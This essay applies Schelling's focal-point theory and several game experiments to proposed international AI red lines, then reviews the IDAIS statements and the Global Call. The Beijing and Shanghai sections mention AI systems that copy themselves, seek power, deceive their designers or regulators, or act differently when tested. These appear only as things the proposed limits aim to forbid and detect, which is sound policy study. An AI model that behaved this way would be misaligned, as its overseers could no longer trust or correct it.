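# International red lines for AI: which proposed limits are clear and observable enough to hold

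## Focal points and red lines

International red lines for artificial intelligence (AI) are limits that no AI system, developer or user in any country should cross, whatever the benefit. The two best-known sets of proposals are the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Chinese and Western scientists issued in Beijing in 2024 at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have signed the Global Call, which asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The acts these proposals would prohibit range from letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons to letting it copy itself.

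No authority stands above states to enforce such limits. The United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, are rivals, and each has reason to keep a limit only while it expects the other to keep it. The American economist Thomas Schelling studied the same problem during the Cold War. He concluded that enemies can keep to a limit without trusting each other or even talking, but that few limits are obvious enough for each side to count on the other to see them.

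### Coordination without communication

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) begins with people who want the same thing. A man and his wife lose each other in a department store and have no plan for meeting. He gains little by working out where she would most like to be, because she is trying to go where he will go, and he will go where he thinks she expects him. This guessing could go on forever, but they can meet if some spot is so obvious that each is sure the other is sure of it. Such an outcome is a focal point, which people converge on because each expects the others to expect it. It works because it is salient, meaning that it stands out from the alternatives in a way that each party expects the others to notice.

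Schelling tried a set of puzzles like this on an informal sample that he called unscientific. In one, partners win a prize if both name the same side of a coin. Thirty-six people chose heads and six chose tails. If people from that group were paired at random, about three pairs in four would match, compared with half for real coin tosses. Heads wins only because people say "heads or tails" in that order, and everyone knows that everyone does.

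Another puzzle asks two people to find each other in New York City without having agreed on a place or time and with no way to communicate. A majority of respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling gave a local reason for the choice of station in *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman 2005), an interview for a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Many of the respondents were Yale students in the 1950s, when most New England colleges admitted only men or only women. Couples met in New York, and all their trains ran to Grand Central. Later students Schelling asked almost never chose the station.

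Which focal points stand out depends on who is looking for them. Schelling remarked that ordinary people lost on a circular plain might walk to its centre, but only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregularly shaped one. Similarly, a limit that seems obvious to machine-learning researchers may mean little to the officials who would have to comply with it.

Prominence also doesn't help people coordinate if several options share it. Schelling asked people to meet somewhere on a map with one house and many crossroads. All eleven who chose the house met, but the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

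### When the parties are rivals

Tacit bargaining occurs when parties with conflicting interests cannot or will not negotiate openly. Schelling adapted the coin puzzle to this situation. If both players name heads, player A gets $3 and player B gets $2. If both name tails, the sums are reversed, and if they differ, neither gets anything. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, even though heads favoured A.

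Schelling rightly took this as a success, though matching every A with every B gives agreement in about 58 per cent of cases, down from about 75 in the friendly version. Almost all the gain over coin-tossing went to the A's, who averaged $1.66. The B's averaged $1.25, which is what tossing coins would have paid. Even so, the B's could not have done better by holding out for tails, which was worth about 80 cents to a B against those A's, compared with about $1.45 for heads. A focal point can bind the party it disadvantages because no other outcome is available without an agreement.

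Players coordinated better when the convention was stronger. In one game, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, and the largest prize went to the player whose letter came first. Most players wrote ABC. Based on their answers, about 55 per cent of possible trios would have agreed on that order. If players had chosen at random, less than 3 per cent of trios would have agreed on any order.

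In the puzzle closest to war, players acted as two opposing commanders on a map. Each wanted as much territory as possible and had to order troops to a line without knowing the other's orders. If the lines overlapped, the two sides would fight, and a gap between the lines would create instability. Fourteen players on each side drew their line exactly along the river. The fifteen who ignored it drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them avoided a clash. Players could in principle have coordinated on a road just as well, but the map had several roads to choose from and only one river.

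Schelling also noticed that extra detail can spoil a focal point. In one of his problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without conferring, and most respondents chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he cluttered the problem with family sizes and spending habits, most chose equal shares instead. He suggested that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can multiply the definitions of every term until that outcome no longer stands out. Any government or company that dislikes a proposed AI limit could do the same, since words like "autonomous" and "self-improvement" can be defined in many ways.

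### "None" and "some"

The armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas on the battlefield in Europe, and Schelling thought this restraint was largely tacit. Other possible rules included using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these might have been fairer to one side or the other. But enemies who cannot talk have no way to settle how much gas such rules would allow, where and in what circumstances, and a rule of "no gas" avoids those questions. From cases like this, Schelling drew his main conclusion about limited war, that tacit agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree".

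Schelling found the same pattern in the Korean War. American aircraft did not bomb bases in China, and Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets so that the raids formally began in Korea (Schelling 2005, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*). Nationality served as a limit in the same way as territory. Schelling said in this Nobel lecture that a single company of American infantry in someone else's war would count as deeper involvement than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

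Schelling's model case is nuclear weapons. By about 1960 engineers could build nuclear weapons with less explosive force than the largest conventional bombs, so physical effects no longer clearly separated the two. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, had already called the distinction false in 1953 and wanted to break it down. Schelling argued that the line rests on shared expectation: "What makes atomic weapons different is a powerful tradition that they are different." In *Arms and Influence*, a later book that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length, he asked why a limit that allowed ten weapons would not allow eleven or a hundred, and why one that allowed strikes on airfields would not allow strikes on bridges. By the time of his Nobel lecture the tradition had lasted sixty years, and the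 Soviet Union had lost a war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons.

One can dispute how much of that record the focal point explains. Schelling acknowledged that fear of retaliation accounts for much of the restraint between the two superpowers. His better evidence is restraint towards countries that had no nuclear weapons, though some of those, like China in 1950, had a nuclear-armed ally. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, the RAND strategist Brodie rejected the idea that escalation follows once someone crosses a set barrier. He thought that using nuclear weapons, or threatening to, was at least as likely to check a war as to widen it, and that the enemy's intentions mattered more than the category of weapon. Schelling thought the line could be destroyed. An official who wanted it gone could use a small weapon on a minor occasion to accustom everyone to the next use. Arms controllers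 opposed even nuclear explosions for digging canals because they feared making such explosions ordinary.

Schelling thought focal points also matter, though less, when parties can talk, as governments negotiating over AI would. In most bargains, both sides would accept a range of terms rather than walk away, and each knows the other could concede a little more, so they need a reason to stop at a particular point. A party that has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and stay there, but at 49 the other side will expect it to keep conceding. Fifty has no special merit except as an obvious place to stop when the parties ask, "If not here, where?"

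His evidence about open negotiation, however, was mostly analogy with the silent games, and one of his examples suggests the opposite. The Geneva conventions contained detailed rules on prisoners and on how to mark a hospital roof, and the countries fighting the Second World War followed them to a remarkable extent. Diplomats had worked out the details before the war, and each army wanted its own prisoners treated well. Detailed rules can therefore hold if they exist before a crisis and both sides gain from reciprocity.

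### What counts as a red line

A red line is a limit declared in advance that an AI system, its developer or its user must not cross. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* add that the prohibited act must be too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports a practical reason for stating limits this way, given by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. General-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that "safe" is hard to define, but people can write down some things they definitely do not want a system to do.

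Declaring a limit can matter even if the other side never accepts it. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to pick the same letter from five, and one of them proposed R just before the referee cut off communication. Eight of the nine players who heard the proposal chose R, though it paid them $2 and another letter would have paid $5. The effect depends on there being only one proposal, but AI negotiators face several competing lists of red lines, and the Global Call offers examples of possible lines without endorsing any.

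A red line marks an act that would call for a response, while a threat states what the response would be, though people in diplomacy often use "red line" to mean a threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling discusses threats that are hard to make credible because they commit a country to something it might prefer not to do. A red line can hold without a stated penalty if each side fears that one breach would make the other limits fail too.

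A red line may or may not be backed by a treaty rule, and treaties contain many rules, such as those on reporting, that nobody would call red lines. All the European participants in the Second World War had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, but Schelling denied that their signatures explain why they did not use gas. In the passages that Isegoria reprints, he treats the Protocol as an agreement that both sides could choose to keep, with retaliation in kind as the sanction.

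Company safety thresholds are easily confused with red lines because the companies' critics and supporters both use the term for them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a closed meeting of 76 experts in London, counts Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework among companies' existing "internal red lines or limits". These thresholds, however, normally set a level of capability at which the developer must add safeguards. Ministers accepted a similar condition at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 27 countries and the European Union undertook to identify risk thresholds that developers must not cross without effective mitigation, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. A developer with the mitigation in place may proceed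 past such a threshold, whereas a red line has no such exception and a company cannot move it by revising its own policy.

A taboo grows out of abstention and needs no declaration, and officials cannot easily abolish it. Eisenhower's government announced more than once that nuclear weapons had become ordinary, but that did not make them so. In 1964 President Johnson could cite nineteen years of non-use as a reason not to use the weapons. Advocates of AI red lines have no comparable record, and for most of their proposals they are trying to establish a taboo by declaration instead.

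### Limits on capability, conduct and use

The Future Society sorts unacceptable AI risks into applications, capabilities and behaviours, which gives three kinds of line.

A capability line limits what an AI system is able to do. For example, the experts in London discussed a rule that no publicly deployed system should be able to generate child sexual abuse material. A developer would cross this line by publicly deploying a system that could produce such material, even if nobody had yet requested any.

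A conduct line limits what a system does. The OECD.AI post gives the example of a system that must never claim to be human, even if a user instructs it to. A system capable of making that claim breaches the line only when it does so.

A use line limits what people or states may use AI for. The clearest example in the Global Call is a ban on giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A government would breach this line by deciding to hand over that authority, however well the system performed.

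Campaigners do not always separate limits on use from limits on capability. The Global Call divides its examples into uses and "behaviors", but explains behaviours as what AI systems "can do", which describes capability. The difference matters when applying Schelling's theory, because his main example is a limit on use. The nuclear powers have thousands of warheads and the training to fire them, but since 1945 they have refrained from using them in war. Limits on possession were a separate effort, with their own treaty and inspections. Nobody could miss a nuclear explosion in a war, but a developer could build and test a system with a forbidden capability without any outsider knowing.

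## Three tests for a line that rivals could keep

Schelling's examples suggest three tests for a red line that rivals must keep without a common enforcer. The line should mark a difference in kind, the rivals should mutually recognise it, and each should be able to see when the other crosses it. The line against using nuclear weapons in war passes all three. Many proposed limits on AI pass only one or two, so each test needs its own definition.

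A line marks a difference in kind if the permitted side contains none of the forbidden thing and the forbidden side contains any amount of it. One way to check is to see whether small steps can lead from one side to the other. They can't turn conventional fighting into the use of a nuclear weapon, but they can turn a permitted training run into a forbidden one if the limit is a number of operations. The wording of a rule can hide this problem. "No help with weapons of mass destruction" sounds like none versus some, but help ranges from a school chemistry lesson to a working recipe, and somebody has to decide where on that range the ban begins. In the forum thread *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, a commenter complained that AI progress comes from many small improvements, which makes clear lines hard to draw. That is a good argument against many capability lines, but a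 weaker one against use lines, which a government crosses by making a decision.

For mutual recognition, the parties must agree on which acts are forbidden, and each must know that the others agree. If two governments agree without knowing it, each will prepare for a rival that reads the rule more loosely. Negotiators could check for this by giving officials on both sides the same borderline cases and asking how they would judge each one and how they think the other side would.

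Observability is the chance that the other parties notice a crossing in time to respond. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme. Western governments suspected it, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. The convention did well on the other two tests, because it banned a whole class of weapons and everybody understood what it banned. False alarms also matter, because an inspector who reported every large data centre as a violation would never miss a crossing, but the reports wouldn't help anyone tell violations from permitted activity.

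### Two similar lists

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Altman (2015) studied how states get round each other's red lines, usually by fait accompli. In a later lecture, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) compared this tactic to a thief grabbing a wallet and betting that the owner won't attack to get it back. Red lines are vulnerable to it if they are arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete, weaknesses that Altman calls "types of gray areas, in essence".

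An arbitrary line fails the test of a difference in kind because nothing distinguishes it from other places where the declarer could have drawn it. At the United Nations in 2012, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line on a chart to show how far Iran's uranium enrichment could go. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, discusses it alongside the American line on Syria's chemical weapons. A country enriching uranium can approach such a mark gradually, and its neighbours may wonder why the mark isn't slightly higher or lower. Imprecision undermines mutual recognition, and nobody can observe when an unverifiable line is crossed.

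The three tests do not cover incompleteness. A line is incomplete if it leaves another route to the same end. For example, a ban on reprocessing plutonium is incomplete if a country can still enrich uranium. Rivals could keep such a line and gain little from it. Incompleteness mostly affects whether a line is worth keeping, although a party that sees its rival reach the same end by the other route will probably lose interest in keeping it.

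The World Economic Forum's March 2025 article *AI red lines*, with contributions from Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on AI, lists three properties a red line should have. It should be clear, meaning well-defined and measurable; violations should be obviously unacceptable; and it should apply universally, across contexts, places and times. The article acknowledges that some of its own examples fall short. Whether advice on weapons of mass destruction counts as effective depends on the user's intent and background knowledge, and laws on defamation and discrimination vary by country.

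Clarity and universality both help rivals interpret a line the same way. Obvious unacceptability adds the severity of the harm, which salience leaves out. The two are separate because a terrible act can be hard to define, and a clearly defined act can do little damage.

The bigger gap concerns observability. A rival may be unable to check a "measurable" red line, since a company can test its own system in private and keep the results. The article relies on certification, monitoring and penalties, which a national regulator can impose on companies but two rival states would have to negotiate. It also calls for red lines that are hard to comply with, so that developers have to build better safeguards than output filters. That makes sense within one country, but between rivals, a rule that is hard to obey also increases the reward for cheating, and one that developers can break by mistake will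 produce more disputes about intent.

### What the experiments found

Economists have since tested the idea behind Schelling's informal puzzles under controlled conditions. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked 88 students to answer questions such as "name a colour" in any way they liked. Another 90 students answered the same questions but had an incentive to match an unseen partner. Half of those trying to match gave "John" as a boy's name, compared with 9 per cent of the first group. The most common answer sometimes changed as well. The first group most often named blue (39 per cent) and the number 7 (11 per cent), while those trying to match most often named red (59 per cent) and the number 1 (40 per cent).

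People trying to coordinate therefore looked for an answer that some rule picked out, such as the first of the counting numbers, rather than naming whatever came to mind. A survey in which each government names the AI risks it fears most would be poor evidence of mutual recognition of red lines, because it would resemble the answers of the students who had no partner. The results also show that coordination can be weak when the options are open-ended. Two students from the matching group would both have written 1 only about 16 per cent of the time.

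All of these players wanted the same thing, but *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports what happened when partners' interests differed slightly. Players chose between X and Y and earned money only if they matched. When either match paid both players $5, about three-quarters chose X, so 64 per cent of random pairs would match. When X paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and Y paid the reverse, the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, worse than tossing coins. Most players had chosen the option that gave the extra ten cents to their partner, presumably because they expected the partner to insist on it. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the option that favoured themselves, and the rate was 46 or 47 per cent.

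A famous label was not enough to make people's choices match reliably. When either choice paid $100, nine in ten people in Chicago chose the Sears Tower over a less well-known building, but a one-dollar difference in payoffs cut the expected rate of matching choices to about half.

These results are much less encouraging than Schelling's coin game between rivals. They matter for AI because almost any limit will burden one country more than another. A cap on training would hurt whoever is ahead, and a ban on some military use would hurt whoever had planned to rely on it. But Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and colleagues (2013), in *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems*, found that cues with no effect on payoffs, such as which player an object lay nearer to, still helped people divide things when their interests conflicted. Governments can also talk to each other, unlike Crawford's players. Salience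 probably helps most when a line burdens each side about equally, and nobody should count on it to overcome a large difference.

*Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied a different problem, in which danger begins at some point on a scale. Players in groups of ten each had 20 chips to keep or contribute to a common effort. Each player's first ten chips cost 10 cents apiece to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 apiece. Every chip contributed returned 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Players could propose targets and make pledges before they contributed, but these were not binding.

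Most groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips avoided the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

This happens because uncertainty about the threshold makes any one chip less likely to decide whether disaster occurs. Suppose everyone else gives 15 chips and the threshold is exactly 150. A player who gives 14 instead of 15 saves €1 and loses €15 for certain. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player. With the 5-cent return, the chip is worth 20 cents but costs €1. By the same calculation, a player gains from giving the chip only if the range of uncertainty is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Sensitivity of Collective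 Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points*, varied the range and found a similarly sharp change. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small, and almost never did when it was large.

Nobody knows how large a training run must be before it becomes dangerous, or whether size is even the right measure, so fear of the danger won't hold companies or governments to any particular number. But while the threshold in these experiments was set by nature and players could not change it, rivals in AI can agree on a line well short of any plausible danger and rely on reciprocity to keep it. They then need a good enough chance of catching each other's violations.

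### How good does detection have to be?

A repeated game gives a rough answer. Two rivals decide in each period whether to stay behind a line. Each gets c per period while both hold back. A party that crosses unseen while the other holds back gets t, which is more than c. Each party weights the next period by δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. If a party crosses, the other sees it with probability p. If neither crosses, there is a false alarm with probability q. Either a sighting or a false alarm ends restraint for good, and each party then gets d per period, which is less than c.

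Call the total value of collapse D. It is worth d in every period from then on, so D = d/(1 − δ). A party that never crosses can expect a total of V, where

V = c + δ[(1 − q)V + qD]

It gets c now. In the next period, it is either still in the same position or, after a false alarm, in the collapse. Subtracting D from both sides and rearranging gives

V − D = (c − d)/(1 − δ(1 − q))

A party that crosses in every period until its rival notices can expect U, where U = t + δ[(1 − p)U + pD]. The same steps give

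U − D = (t − d)/(1 − δ(1 − p))

Restraint holds if V is at least as large as U, and therefore if

(c − d)/(1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ (t − d)/(1 − δ(1 − p))

The top of each fraction is what a party gains per period compared with collapse, and the bottom reflects how soon that gain is likely to end. The condition also rules out crossing once and then returning to restraint, because a single crossing benefits a party exactly when repeated crossing does.

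Solving for p makes the trade-offs easier to see. Let r be the temptation ratio, (t − d)/(c − d). Then

p ≥ rq + (r − 1)(1 − δ)/δ

The table sets c at 3 and d at 1.

| Payoff from an unseen crossing (t) | Weight on the next period (δ) | Rate of false alarms (q) | Chance of detection needed (p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.94 |
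| 20 | 0.9 | 0.05 | No value is high enough |

If the temptation is modest and the parties are patient, a one-in-nine chance of detection per period is enough, because a cheat risks losing many future periods of restraint. But if an unseen crossing is worth 20, detection must be nearly certain, and each percentage point of false alarms raises the required chance of detection by 9.5 points. With a false-alarm rate above about 0.6 per cent, restraint fails even if the parties catch every crossing.

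These payoffs are only illustrations, since nobody has measured what a country would gain by secretly crossing an AI line. A developer that lets a chatbot pose as a human gains some customers, but one that secretly automates its own research might gain a decisive lead. The same inspectors could be good enough to enforce a rule against the first but not the second.

Several assumptions make the model optimistic when applied to AI. It assumes that a party caught crossing the line falls back to d. If that party keeps a lead that leaves it at least as well off as under restraint, no rate of detection will deter it, which is why observability includes noticing in time to respond. The model also takes mutual recognition for granted by assuming that both parties interpret each sighting the same way. It gives them the same payoffs, but in reality each would face its own version of the condition,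 and restraint would depend on whichever was more tempted to cross. The value of δ could also be low, because a government that expects the AI race to be decided within a few years has little reason to protect a bargain whose benefits arrive over decades.

The model is too harsh in assuming that rivals end restraint forever after one alarm. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses cartels that respond to suspicious prices with a price war of limited length, then cooperate again. Suppose the rivals in the second row of the table suspended restraint for three periods instead of permanently. False alarms would do less damage, and restraint would be worth 17.8 more than collapse instead of 13.8. But the punishment for cheating would also be milder, so the chance of detection would have to rise from 0.21 to 0.51 to deter it.

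The model also assumes that a party will act when it sees a crossing. The best-known red line of this century ran into trouble on that point.

### Syria, 2012 and 2013

At an impromptu news conference on 20 August 2012, President Obama warned Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria that the United States would change its calculations if it saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" (quoted in NK News, *Donald Trump's red line*). Many American presidents since the Second World War had also issued warnings to opponents, according to *Red Lines for War* (2015).

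"No chemical weapons" is a clear limit because it rests on a difference in kind, and the world had treated these weapons as a separate category since the First World War. Obama's wording lost some of that clarity. By saying "a whole bunch", he made the limit depend on a quantity he did not define. He also included "moving around" the weapons as well as using them, and an army might move its stocks simply to keep them away from rebels. He was vague about the response too, but that matters less because a state can know what it must not do without knowing the penalty.

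Mutual recognition was partial. Syrian officials had said they would not use chemical weapons against their own people, so they knew what sort of act was at issue. After the attacks began, they accepted that such an act would be a crime but blamed the rebels, and a government that lies about a breach in this way usually recognises the line.

Syria's use of chemical weapons was easier to observe when the attack was larger. In April 2013, the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The agencies did not reach high confidence until June, when they estimated 100 to 150 deaths. After the much larger attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta on 21 August, videos appeared within hours. The American government counted 1,429 dead, and United Nations inspectors who were already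 in the city confirmed the use of sarin in September.

The United States did not strike Syria. Britain's parliament voted against taking part, Obama asked Congress for approval, and before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. *The Thick Red Line* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2017) concludes that, whether or not the policy was wise, the United States bungled its execution and needlessly damaged relations with France.

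The result was a partial success. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But it did not give up everything, and government forces used sarin again in 2017. They also dropped chlorine, which the disarmament plan had left in the country because it has many civilian uses. In Altman's terms, that part of the arrangement was incomplete.

Critics of red lines often cite this case. An essay about Russia that Almendron republished uses it to argue that limits are almost never fixed, since leaders can quickly change their minds about what they will accept. The AI safety researcher David Manheim makes a similar complaint about limits on AI. He supports red lines if they have force behind them, but compares the current ones to a "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign that officials move down whenever the reservoir falls. *Refining MAIM*, the Machine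 Intelligence Research Institute's analysis of a proposal for states to deter each other's dangerous AI projects, requires both a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to penalize anyone who crosses it.

Passing the three tests isn't enough, because someone must also be willing to respond when the line is crossed. But that willingness depends more on the parties and their situation than on where the line lies, and Syria was an unusually hard case. Obama was threatening to enter a war on behalf of people who had no chemical weapons. Assad was not giving up gas in exchange for American restraint, so the United States had no restraint to withdraw. In a reciprocal arrangement, such as the mutual avoidance of gas in the Second World War, the injured party can respond by doing the forbidden thing itself. That threat is easier to carry out and more believable than the threat of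 a new war, but it is alarming if the forbidden thing is an AI system that nobody can control.

Altman and Powers wrote *When Redlines Fail* (2022) as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border. They warned that an adversary can ignore a red line, but did not think the United States should abandon red lines altogether.

### Does a line permit everything short of it?

In May 2013, three months before the Ghouta chemical attack, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that the war in Syria had already killed about as many people as the immediate effects of the atomic bomb on Nagasaki. Almost all of the Syrian dead had been killed by conventional means. The commentary asked whether the United States cared more about the method of killing than the result. When a leader singles out one act as intolerable, an opponent can reasonably conclude that the leader will tolerate others.

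There is plenty of evidence that states take advantage of this. Altman (2018), in *Advancing without Attacking*, shows how they work around red lines, applying pressure but stopping just short of the clear use of force. His main case is the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49, when the Soviet Union closed the land routes into West Berlin and the Western powers supplied the city by air. RAND describes Russia, China and Iran using measures short of war to exploit and stretch American thresholds. In a lecture, Altman counts 36 seizures of islands by states since 1918, of which only the seizure of the Falklands led to war. He concludes that a clear declaratory policy "is no panacea". Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to set the line and too little on the adversary's goals.

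But much of this evidence is about unclear lines. Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 that Altman studied took place where a border was ambiguous or an island lay awkwardly between two countries. States do press against limits, and they press hardest where they can dispute that a limit exists. That is a reason to prefer limits based on differences in kind rather than degree. A company can always stop one per cent below a limit on computing power, but a general has no similar option just short of a nuclear explosion.

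A qualitative line can still leave substitutes, as Syria's conventional bombing shows, but it should be compared with having no line at all. Assad's army was already killing civilians with artillery and aircraft, and nobody has shown that it killed more of them because Obama had forbidden gas. President Macron of France announced a similar line in 2017. Institut Montaigne reports one expert's complaint that this line had become "invisible", but still defends the special stigma on weapons that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians. Macron's second red line, on humanitarian access, achieved nothing in Ghouta. Access is a matter of degree, and a government can let in one convoy and stop the next.

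A red line does harm if it replaces other rules, for example if legislators ban AI systems from copying themselves and then treat AI safety as settled. The World Economic Forum article presents its list as a starting point that does not cover every kind of bad behaviour. Drafters can also set a line early enough that whatever falls just short of it is tolerable. But an earlier line forbids more useful work and increases the temptation to cross it.

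### Can a treaty make any line work?

A limit may not need to be obvious if governments can write it down. A treaty can define its terms, choose an arbitrary number and make that number the point where everyone expects everyone else to stop. The Geneva conventions did this for the detailed treatment of prisoners. Ordinary law works the same way. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is arbitrary, but drivers know it and know that the police know it.

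This objection is largely right about mutual recognition. A good text can replace natural salience, at least until a case arises that its drafters did not foresee. A treaty can also improve observability by giving inspectors the right to enter a site. But it cannot reduce the reward for cheating, or make an act visible if inspectors have no way to see it. The Biological Weapons Convention had a text and many signatories, but no inspectors.

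The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how drafting can make a limit easier to check. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Because the limit was zero, a single such missile would be a violation, and inspectors did not have to count how many a base held. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection.

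The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a new cruise missile that could fly further than 500 kilometres. Russia displayed the missile in January 2019 and said that its maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States did not believe this and left the treaty that August.

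## What has been proposed and how governments have answered

No text on AI is nearly as precise as the missile treaty. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and two dozen governments have signed statements, calls and declarations about the dangers of AI. Most of these texts describe a danger but leave the limit for others to define.

### The five Beijing lines

In Beijing in March 2024, IDAIS participants proposed the first five limits in a list that later meetings would extend. All five are rules about AI systems and include no obligations for companies or states.

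| Line | What no AI system should do | Kind of line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "Be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance"; making a new system "of similar or greater abilities" counts too | Capability |
| Power-seeking | Take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Conduct |
| Assisting weapon development | "Substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction; breaching the conventions on biological and chemical weapons counts too | Capability, in practice |
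| Cyberattacks | "Be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Capability |
| Deception | "Be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | Capability |

Three of the five lines contain the words "be able to", so they restrict capability. Only the power-seeking line clearly restricts conduct, since a system with every means of gathering influence could comply by not using them.

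The weapons line is harder to classify because its wording describes an effect on people, but in practice it limits capability. A strict reader could say the line is crossed only when somebody's ability has grown, but no sensible regulator would wait for that. Testers would have to estimate uplift in advance, meaning how much the system adds to what a person could do with the tools they would otherwise have. The part about the conventions is also imprecise. Those treaties bind states, and the drafters did not explain whether an AI system could itself violate one or could only help a government do so.

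Four of the lines depend on a word of degree: "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". The line on self-copying and self-improvement does not, though someone would still have to measure whether a new system's abilities were similar to the old one's.

The scientists knew that inspectors could not apply these red lines as written. They wanted researchers to turn the lines into tests before any system had a meaningful chance of crossing one. In the meantime, they proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Under their proposal, countries whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

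Their most useful idea for rivals was to require developers to show, through experiments, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", that a system would not cross a line. Outsiders can see whether a developer has submitted a proof, even though they can't see whether a model is able to deceive its makers. But nobody could write a convincing proof. Six months later, participants in the same series of dialogues conceded that the science needed to control advanced systems did not yet exist.

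### What Venice and Shanghai added

The scientists made that concession in Venice in September 2024, where they turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might cross a red line or come close to one. A model below the threshold would need only light testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment.

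An early-warning threshold is a matter of degree, so it is open to Schelling's question of why it should be here and not slightly further on. But a developer that passes it has to explain itself and doesn't have to stop, so rivals have less reason to fight over its exact position. They may also learn that a breach is approaching while they can still respond.

The Venice participants acknowledged that states could not yet check each other's claims. They hoped that audits, software records and devices built into AI chips might one day let one government confirm another's declarations of large training runs. These were still research proposals in 2024, and the participants asked governments and philanthropists to fund them.

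Participants in the dialogue's July 2025 meeting in Shanghai asked for global red lines that others could verify. They wanted the lines to concern behaviour and to reflect both what a system can do and what it is inclined to do. They also proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would share information and standardise their tests.

Considering a system's inclination as well as its ability makes a line fairer to developers, because a system that could copy itself but reliably doesn't is less alarming than one that tries. It also makes an inspector's job harder, because one successful test can show that a system is able to copy itself, but showing that it isn't inclined to takes many tests, and they prove little if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

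### The Global Call

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by then. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* now lists more than 90 organisations, along with individuals who include 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

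The signatories include people from both the United States and China, among them Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, while only individual employees signed from the large American laboratories. None of these signatories can commit a government, but their support shows that the idea of a common limit is respectable in both countries.

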